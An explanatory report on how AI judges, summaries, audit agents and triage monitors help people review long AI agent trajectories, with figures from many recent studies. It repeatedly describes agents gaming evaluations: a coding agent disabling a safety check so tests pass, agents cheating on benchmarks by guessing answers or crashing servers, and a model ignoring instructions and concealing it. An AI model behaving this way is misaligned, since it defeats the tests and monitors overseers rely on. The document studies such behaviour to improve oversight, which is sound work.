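A score near 100% on refusals is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a long piece of work was done properly. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested judges on long computer tasks such as preparing a design or publishing a document. People did the tasks instead of agents. They wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair. A judge should pass a recording with its own instruction and fail it with the other, even though the work is competent in both cases. In one swapped case, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the person had drawn a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it correctly, taking 115 steps in total.

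After human checks, 523 good and 850 bad cases remained. The reviewers had discarded 327 possible good cases because they couldn't resolve their doubts, which suggests how hard such work is for people to judge. The table shows error rates on the 528 hardest cases, which the researchers picked because three other models often got them wrong. Judges with tools chose which screenshots to open, while the others received the whole recording in one request.

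| Judge | Bad runs wrongly passed | Good runs wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 34.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 19.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 38.5% | 6.2% |

Judges are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good runs and its accuracy on bad runs. Guessing would score 50%. By that measure, GPT-5.5 with tools (80.9%) is only slightly ahead of Qwen with the whole recording (77.6%), but Qwen passed almost four times as many bad runs. GPT-5.5's errors would mostly add reading time, because it flagged good runs more often than it passed bad ones. If 5% of a team's runs were faulty and GPT-5.5 made errors at the rates in the table, it would flag about 313 of every 1,000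 runs, and only 45 of those would be faulty.

The judges had most trouble with side effects, where the work achieves its goal but also does something harmful that nobody requested. Across all the cases, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and named the right kind of fault for 78% of critical mistakes but only 24% of side effects. For Opus 4.7 the figures were 76% and 12%. The judges may have rejected some of the other runs for a different reason, but Opus 4.7 did pass one in which the agent sent a message to the wrong company channel. The disabled check in the billing run is also a side effect, since the crash had gone away.

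These rates are probably worse than a team would see in ordinary use, because the bad runs were designed to be near misses. Agents also crash, stall and get stuck in loops, and those failures are easier to spot. On the remaining 683 cases, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with tools had balanced accuracies of 93% and 95%.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found judges close to human accuracy on a narrower question, whether an agent had completed a given subgoal. They divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step that an agent took, which took between 5 and 20 hours per task. A second person labelled the same steps independently to measure how well people agree. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for people. It cost about $250 to run on the entire set, whereas the human labelling took more than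 5,000 hours. The contrast with AgentHorizon is probably due in part to the narrower question, because a judge has less to overlook in a short, concrete subgoal than in a whole instruction. The 94.1% figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were subgoals wrongly passed and how many were subgoals wrongly failed.

The same judge did much worse at identifying impossible subgoals, such as those that required a menu option that didn't exist. At its highest reasoning setting, it labelled subgoals impossible about 5% of the time, compared with about 15% for people. With reasoning switched off, it did so about 10% of the time. A judge with this weakness will tend to mark the agent down for faults in the test.

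A judge can flag a real error but explain it wrongly. *Counsel* contains 1,131 criticisms that judges made of individual steps in customer-service and data-analysis runs. Three data scientists found 49% of them entirely right. In another 26%, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and it should not have flagged the remaining 25% at all. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, from low to high increased the share of its flags that pointed to a real error from 59% to 84%. At high effort, 58% of its flags also had a correct explanation. (The paper's abstract gives 88% and 65% for the strongest judge, which is more than its pooled counts support.) For a person who will read the trajectory anyway, the location of an error may be more useful than the judge's explanation.

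### Rubrics that make judges harder to fool

Judges tend to give too much credit to failed runs that read well, such as one where the agent politely confirms a booking that never went through. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by having software write the rubric. Using trajectories whose true outcome is known, a language model examines where the current rubric misled the judge and proposes new wording. The software keeps the wording that makes the judge's verdicts agree best with the true outcomes. The researchers then freeze the rubric and test it on different tasks.

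On customer-service runs, the new rubric reduced wrongly passed runs from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The difference comes from three failed runs that a generic rubric passed and the new one caught, and the new rubric made no new errors. If two equally good rubrics disagreed on three runs, one of them would be right on all three about a quarter of the time. The experiment also used one small model as both agent and judge. The method is promising, but the evidence is still limited.

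Xu found a much larger effect from telling a monitor what to check. In these experiments, a customer asks for a personal detail and an assistant replies, sometimes with another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood group where the delivery address should be. A 20-line program can catch every such case, but nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of only 58.9%. The average rose to 83.8% when Xu instructed them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The missing instruction therefore accounted for most of the shortfall, and adding it takes almost no effort. The models were fairly old, with Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, and newer ones may need less help.

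### Length and missing evidence

Long trajectories can be harder to judge because language models get worse at detecting a particular item as the text around it grows. Dubois and colleagues report that judges often struggle with long texts, for example when counting something, but they consider it an open question how much reliability falls with length.

Cases can be hard for reasons other than length, though. In AgentHorizon, the hardest cases had a median of 122 steps and the easier ones 118. Wang and colleagues got their good results by sending each whole trajectory in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's models could handle requests that large, and the others returned errors. A team can check how accurate its own judge is on long trajectories by measuring recall separately for the longest ones, since an average over mostly short ones could hide a drop.

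Tools might help a judge by letting it view only the parts of a recording it needs. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording on average and did much better than when it received everything at once, but Qwen's balanced accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Lù and colleagues caution that the two setups differed in several ways, so the cause of these changes is unclear.

Careful reading doesn't help a judge if the evidence isn't in the record. As You and colleagues point out, a log may not show what happened to the files, the database or the screen. Lù and colleagues measured the effect of missing evidence by withholding parts of the record. When the judge saw the instruction and a list of actions but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%, and it passed 181 of 273 bad runs. When it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%,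 no better than chance.

A judge may also lack background knowledge that any experienced reviewer would have. In one test that Mohl and colleagues studied, agents have to install the software they need, but GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault in the test. In another, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and GPT-5.4 mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. The team had not run it on such conversations while developing the rubric. A judge therefore needs to be validated again when either the type of trajectory or the model changes.

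In the hardest version of Xu's experiment, the leaked value is a plausible address that belongs to somebody else. Nothing in the record distinguishes it from the right one, so all nine models scored at chance, and a better model would have too. They still scored at chance when asked to imagine how a second run would have gone. Showing them the customer's true details raised balanced accuracy only to 68.2%. When Xu also explicitly told six models to compare those details with the reply, all six caught every leak and raised no false alarms.

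## Giving reviewers summaries and audit assistants

A good judge might flag the billing run, but an engineer would still have to approve or reject the repair. Few would read all 140 or so steps first, and most would instead read material an AI had prepared from them.

The table lists six forms this help can take. With any of them, the engineer could still miss step 61, where the agent disabled the check.

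| Form of help | What the engineer gets | How step 61 could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step summary | A sentence or two for each group of steps | Steps 55 to 65 become "repaired the crash and reran the tests" |
| Flowchart | Boxes for reading code, reproducing the crash, repairing and testing | The order is sensible, and the fault is inside one box |
| Cited evidence | Statements about the result, with links to the record | "All 212 tests pass" links to genuine output, and no statement mentions the check |
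| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the repair had to achieve and what the agent took for granted | Nobody put "invoices still match orders" on the list |
| Critique | A list of faults that a model found | The fault isn't on the list, and the engineer assumes the list is complete |
| Audit agent | Answers to questions about the full record | The engineer never asks whether the agent disabled anything |

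### Model-written critiques

In 2022, OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques noticed more flaws. Its later paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to code, using a model called CriticGPT. People wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than the model's own, but contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. People therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which doesn't help with faults the model missed.

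Readers of a critique may also pay less attention to what it leaves out. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but we would expect a narrower range if everyone had the same few issues in mind. A team that wants independent opinions from several reviewers of a run should have them record a first verdict before they see any critique.

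The AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviews on a large scale and surveyed authors and reviewers about them. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues.

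Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

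### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on how people check an agent's run. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

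In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it along the way. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Participants also found the record long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer.

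The second study compared three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text about the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions behind the answer and the requirements it had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

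| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed the process but hid how well the agent had carried out each step. With the specification, some participants felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other displays. Participants were more accurate with the specification, but that may be partly due to the extra time or to easier tasks, since each display came with its own questions.

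For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

The study reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the 41-second difference by a standard deviation of about 62 gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The paper reports this as −0.65 because times were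 shorter with the new display.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

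The intervals are very wide because there were so few participants. The first interval ranges from a very large time saving to a slight loss. It also covers only the cases in which people succeeded, and the saving over all answers was just 5%.

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed the error in 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers that people had rejected with the old display. The escape rate was therefore the same, and the multiplier was 233 divided by 221, or about 1.05.

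The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.0 when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so a team that sent only doubtful cases to a second reviewer would have lost that warning. But the evidence is thin, with only 11 missed errors per display and an interval that barely excludes zero.

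The display itself may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared its contents by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick next to requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met. But participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

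### Looking up an answer and looking for a fault

Two other studies found much larger benefits from redesigning the display. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) turned the records of coding agents into a graph of linked steps. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it went wrong and why. With the graph instead of the ordinary log, their accuracy rose from 76% to 95% and their average time per question fell from 100 seconds to 44. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about two research runs. The new display reduced their average time from 145 seconds to 90. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, partly because one participant did very badly with the old display.

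Participants in both studies started with a specific question. Those asked which step caused a failure knew there had been one, and Zhao and colleagues even told people where in the display to look. The engineer in the billing example has no such hint. These displays would help an engineer who already suspected that the agent had tampered with a check, but the studies don't show that they would lead anyone to suspect it.

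### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A study of court documents shows that assistance can make review both faster and more accurate. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for this work with the Los Angeles Superior Court. A case has about 55 pages. For each of seven requirements, the assistant recommends a decision and quotes the evidence, with links to the original pages. Software discards any quotation it can't find in the files.

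The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases. On average across the seven requirements, assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. The time savings were between 24% and 34% on five of the requirements. The savings on the other two, 7% and 18%, could be due to chance.

A 25.9% time saving lets reviewers check about 1.35 times as much in the same time, provided that the assisted students didn't miss more defects. The published recall figures imply that they missed fewer, finding 75 of 89 defects compared with 67 for unassisted students, although one requirement accounted for six of the extra eight. The time limit may have exaggerated the difference, because any requirement a student hadn't answered after ten minutes counted as satisfied, which probably affected the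 slower group more.

The task suited assistance well. Everybody worked from the same list of requirements, so nobody had to think of the right question. The answer was often a single line in the 55 pages, which a student could check quickly once the assistant had quoted it. Time savings were generally largest where people had to search many pages for a fact, and smaller where they knew where to look or the evidence required more reasoning. Worledge and colleagues suggest using assistants where checking an answer is faster than finding it.

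Agent runs only partly meet this condition. "Did the agent disable a check?" is much like a question about the date of a last payment, because a reader can confirm the answer by opening step 61. But there is no line to quote in answer to "Is anything else wrong with this repair?" A team can therefore expect savings like the court's on the faults it has listed, but it still needs to set aside time to read the runs for other faults.

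Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting leaves the surrounding text on the page, so a reader can still notice something the AI didn't mark.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

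Assistance can also make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences where its AI fact-checker was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided people.

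They then tried ten versions of an assistant. People relied too much on the assistant and accepted its mistakes when it showed the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, it helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. The equivalent for agent runs would be to show reviewers the passages a judge flagged as relevant, but reveal the judge's verdict only after they have given their own.

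As people became more practised at checking facts, however, the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A test with beginners may therefore give the wrong idea of how an assistant will affect experienced reviewers.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people don't open the source. In the study, 917 people answered questions about videos, and most could ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third. In that round, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of the answers right. Those who had watched it were 5 to 9 points less accurate than people without an assistant. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

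People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in general. In the final round, 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones came from people who hadn't watched. To look for the same habit, a team can have its software record whether reviewers opened the steps that a summary cites. Someone who approves a run without opening any of those steps is relying on the summary without checking it.

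### Audit agents

A reviewer can also ask questions of an AI that has access to the whole record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built such an audit agent for the system of the same name, which carries out long scientific analyses. The system's reports, reasoning and code are saved after every query, and the audit agent can search these files and point to the evidence behind a claim.

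To test it, the researchers used AI to write a paper about one of the system's projects, which predicted the effects of mutations in proteins. Language models then suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the work. The researchers removed duplicates, obvious errors and some that would be nearly impossible to find, then planted the remaining 36 in the paper. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to look for errors. Four had the paper, the code and ordinary keyword search, but no AI. The other four also had the audit agent and the saved records.

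| Result | Without audit agent | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper describes this as finding 14 times as many valid errors. The ratio is fragile because the four unaided reviewers found only one planted error between them. If they had found three, the ratio would have been less than five. Only one group had the saved records, so the audit agent was not the only difference between the groups. The comparison group was also not typical, because in practice a researcher checking a code base could use an ordinary coding assistant.

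Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found 3.5 of 36 planted errors, or about 10%, in an hour. That is a large improvement for a reviewer who wants to find some errors, but a review that misses about 90% of them wouldn't justify approving the paper. The study didn't establish how many of the other 19 problems the assisted group reported were real errors in the original work rather than false alarms.

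The audit agent did far better when it checked a list of claims on its own. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues gave it 50 claims about another project, half of which they had falsified, and it identified the false ones with an F1 of 0.965. It had to consider every claim on the list, whereas the human reviewers had to choose what to ask about within an hour. This suggests that a reviewer should first have the audit agent check every claim in the agent's final report, then ask their own questions. The audit agent needs access to the record, because its F1 fell to 0.268 when it had only the report.

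### The average effect of working with AI

These experiments are small and disagree with each other, so an average over more experiments is useful. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments in which people worked with generative AI. By October 2026, it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

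The average difference of −0.35 implies that if a judge is already more accurate than a team's reviewers, letting the reviewers overrule it may on average reduce accuracy. A team should therefore test the judge alone as well as its reviewers with and without help. It may still want a person to decide, for instance because someone must take responsibility, but it will then know how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

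People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind result, because explanations could raise average performance while also making wrong answers more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. Results varied greatly between experiments, which covered speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the averages can't predict how much a particular review tool will help.

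### Checking what a summary leaves out

A summary can hide the decisive step without containing anything false. For the billing run, an AI might write: "The agent reproduced the crash, tried two repairs that caused a safety check to fail, and then found a configuration in which all 212 tests pass. It also renamed a variable and updated the documentation." Every statement is accurate, but the word "configuration" hides the disabled check, and a reader has no reason to click on that word.

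Several things make such omissions likely. Step 61 is one short action among about 140, so a summarizer that allots space by length will give it almost none. The agent's final message is a convenient outline for a summary, but it omits the disabled check. A summarizer also can't identify what matters without information about why invoices should match orders. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on actions they could observe.

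One way to check for these omissions is to have other people review the same runs in full, without seeing the summaries or the first verdicts, and then compare the verdicts. Asking reviewers whether they find the summaries useful won't reveal the omissions, since they don't know what they haven't seen. Each reviewer should read some runs in full and others as summaries, so that differences in skill aren't mistaken for effects of the format. Nobody should see the same run twice. Reviewers should also record their time and confidence.

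Suppose a team does this with 40 runs that it knows to be faulty, some of them with planted faults. Reviewers who read the full run reject 34, and those who read the summary reject 26. Only the full reader found the fault in 10 runs, and only the summary reader found it in 2. If the formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The team should also include sound runs, to see how often readers of each format wrongly reject them.

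The next step is to look at the 10 summaries whose readers missed a fault. If eight of them omit the decisive step, the team should change the summarizer, perhaps by requiring it to list every test, check or permission that the agent altered. If the summaries include the step but readers overlooked it, the problem is the layout or the readers' attention, and a longer summary could make it worse.

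People who read the full runs also miss faults, so a third person should settle disagreements between them and the summary readers. A fault that both readers miss won't show up as a disagreement, so the set also needs some runs whose faults the team already knows. Even if summary readers catch every fault in 30 faulty runs, summaries could still be causing them to miss nearly 10% of faults, by the same arithmetic as for clean audits. The team should repeat the check when it changes the summarizer, and again after reviewers have had a few months' practice.

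## Choosing which trajectories people read

Summaries and audit agents reduce the time a person spends reviewing each run. An organisation with thousands of runs will still leave most unread, so it needs a way to choose which ones people read.

The usual method is triage, in which people read the runs that a monitor flags. They also spend part of their time on a random sample of unflagged runs to find out what the monitor misses.

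### Ten thousand runs and 200 hours

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month, and 100 of them are faulty. A person needs 30 minutes to review each run, so reading them all would take 5,000 hours, but reviewers have only 200. Assume for now that they notice every fault in the runs they read.

Without a monitor, people pick runs at random and have time to read 400. That is 4% of the total, so they can expect to find about 4 of the 100 faulty runs.

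A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 80 of the faulty runs and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones, or 278 in all. People would read those in 139 hours and find 80 faulty runs, 20 times as many as before. Finding 80 without a monitor would take about 4,000 hours, so the multiplier is about 20 for the whole budget, or 29 for only the hours spent on flagged runs.

In the other 61 hours, reviewers can read 122 of the 9,722 unflagged runs, chosen at random. The monitor missed 20 faulty runs, so the reviewers have only about a 22% chance of reading at least one of them in a given month. A flagged run is about 140 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one, so a manager who counts faults found per hour will be tempted to cancel the random reading.

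Cancelling it is a problem because a monitor mostly finds what its rubric describes. If nobody thought of disabled checks when writing the rubric, the monitor may pass the billing run and every run like it until somebody happens to read one. The team could then add disabled checks to the rubric and rerun the monitor over all 10,000 runs, so a single lucky find among the 122 might lead to many of the other missed faults.

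Reviewers may skim a run if they know the monitor passed it. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewers mostly stopped checking when their instructions described errors as rare. A team can guard against this by mixing the random runs with the flagged ones and revealing the monitor's verdict only after the reviewer has given their own. Flagged runs then take longer to read, because reviewers can't go straight to the step the monitor flagged.

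### What a clean sample proves

If the reviewers find no fault in the 122 unflagged runs they read, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.4% of all unflagged runs are faulty. This limit comes from the same formula used for clean audits.

The limit is loose because 2.4% of 9,722 is about 236 runs. The clean sample is compatible with 80 faults caught and 236 missed, a recall of 25%. If the reviewers find one faulty run, it represents about 80, which puts the estimated recall at 50%. In this example, the recall estimated from a month's audit is therefore either 100% or at most 50%, while the true recall is 80%.

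Tighter limits take far more reading:

| Failure rate to rule out among unflagged runs | Clean reads needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 749 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

Showing that fewer than 0.2% of unflagged runs are faulty would take nearly four months' budget, leaving nothing for the flagged runs. It would also probably fail, because the true rate in the example is just over 0.2%. At that rate, 1,500 reads would find about three faulty runs on average, and the chance of finding none is below 5%. A monitor has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If the monitor in the example had missed only 2 faulty runs instead of 20, a sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about 72% of the time.

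The company could pool its monthly samples, which would give it 1,464 reads after a year. By then it would probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor, and reads from the old pair are weak evidence about the new pair.

People also miss faults, which loosens the limits further. If reviewers notice only 80% of faults, 122 clean reads rule out failure rates above about 3%, rather than above 2.4%.

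### When flags swamp the reviewers

Reviewers can read 400 runs in the 200 hours. If 1% of runs are faulty, they won't have time to read every flagged run once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 3.2%. Whether they run out of time also depends on how common faults are. When CAISI searched its old test records, the share of runs that succeeded by cheating ranged from at least 0.1%, for coding agents that looked up newer versions of the code, to at least 4.8%, for agents that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

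The table uses those two rates and the original 1%, with recall still at 80%. When more than 400 runs are flagged, people read a random sample of 400 of them.

| Faulty runs | False-alarm rate | Runs flagged | Hours to read all flags | Flags that are right | Faulty runs found through flags in 200 hours | Found without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 208 | 104 | 4% | 8 | 0.4 |
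| 0.1% | 10% | 1,007 | 504 | 0.8% | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 2% | 278 | 139 | 29% | 80 | 4 |
| 1% | 5% | 575 | 288 | 14% | 56 | 4 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,070 | 535 | 7% | 30 | 4 |
| 4.8% | 2% | 574 | 287 | 67% | 267 | 19 |

Even with a 10% false-alarm rate, a monitor is a much better way to choose runs than random selection. But the flagged runs take up all the reading time, and people still leave more than half of them unopened. With no time to read randomly chosen runs, the team can't learn what the monitor misses.

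People can then find more faults with a stricter monitor, even though its recall is lower. Suppose the team raises the score at which the monitor flags a run, which cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and recall from 80% to 70%. The monitor now flags 169 runs. People read them all in about 85 hours and find 70 faulty runs, up from 56. They have time left to read 231 randomly chosen runs.

In the last row of the table, real faults are the main burden, and having people read more trajectories is a poor way to deal with them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators find and discard violations by hand when they are rare, but when they are common, build an AI judge into the scoring that automatically marks those runs as failures.

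A second, stronger judge can also reduce the reading by checking the flagged runs before people do. In the original example, suppose it discards 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real faults. People then read 96 runs instead of 278 and find 76 faulty runs in 48 hours. Of the 182 runs the judge discards, 4 are faulty, or about 2.2%. That is ten times the rate among runs the monitor never flagged, so some of the runs people read at random should come from those the judge discarded.

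When faults are very rare, the false-alarm rate has to be much lower. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Mythos Preview model occasionally ignores instructions in order to get around technical obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002% of completions, the company's monitoring found the model being dishonest about this or making it harder to notice. If runs were faulty at that rate, a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 12,500 false alarms for each fault it caught, and these would take more than 6,000 hours to read.

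Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related backlog. The company uses automated review to look for flaws in the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and a person had to decide on each flagged task. By spring 2026, flaws were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and put those back only once they were fixed.

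In some cases, human reviewers had also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. These flags were on training tasks, not trajectories, but a reviewer whose last 20 flags were all false could easily make the same mistake. If reviewers in the original example wrongly dismissed a quarter of the correct flags, they would find 60 faulty runs instead of 80, even though the monitor's recall would be unchanged.

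### Review at CAISI and METR

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript. Its three model reviewers each rated their confidence, from 1 to 10, that an agent had cheated. The published results count runs with an average rating of 5 or more. People then confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others, so the rates above are lower bounds.

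Averaging several models' scores makes the result less sensitive to one model's mistakes. It can also hide a fault that only one model detects, because scores of 10, 1 and 1 average 4. A team with time to spare could have people read any run that at least one model scores highly, and use the average for its published figures.

CAISI began developing its rubrics with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged, for instance, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flags, and the team tightened the rubric. The reasoning is that people can correct false alarms when they read the flags, but they won't see faults that the reviewers never flag.

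Some of the false alarms came from missing or unclear information, which is easy to fix. The reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions and told them whether the agent had succeeded. Unclear task rules also caused false alarms. One test's rules forbade agents from looking up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. Rewriting such rules reduced false alarms.

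Evaluators also have to decide whether a person should read runs in which a model tried to cheat and failed. In the hacking puzzles, every model CAISI tested tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses worked. A monitor that flagged every guess would give people too many runs to read in which guessing hadn't affected the score. CAISI had its reviewers add a separate mark when cheating had directly produced the solution, so people can read those runs first.

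Once someone confirms a fault in one run, the best run to read next may be another attempt at the same task. CAISI found that several of its server-hacking tasks had loopholes that more than one model exploited. METR runs each model six times on each task, so after confirming one case of cheating, its staff have five more runs to check from that model alone.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag possible cheating, so a run that one method misses can still reach a reviewer. The reviewers also decide any score changes and check whether the model had enough tokens to do its work.

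Having several people check each flag, as METR does, guards against the wrongly dismissed flags that Anthropic described, but it takes much more reviewer time. If three people each spent 30 minutes on each of the 278 flagged runs in the example, the review would take 417 hours, more than twice the time available. A team could instead have one person read each flagged run and call in others only for doubtful cases, or for a sample of the flags the first reader dismissed.

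### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use triage on a far larger scale to check the agents their own staff use. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that triggered a moderate-severity alert. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

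If the total was 20 million, the monitor raised one such alert for every 20,000 trajectories. A monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate in the example would have sent people about 400,000 sound runs. OpenAI's system was much more selective, but 1,000 alerts could come from a monitor that rarely makes mistakes or from one that overlooks most faults.

OpenAI has since extended this kind of monitoring. It says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it monitored every trajectory in full, including the model's written reasoning, during the model's internal development and use.

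In Anthropic's pipeline, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months also come to roughly 50 a week. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of reading a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, or companies may tune their monitors to produce about as many flags as a small team can read.

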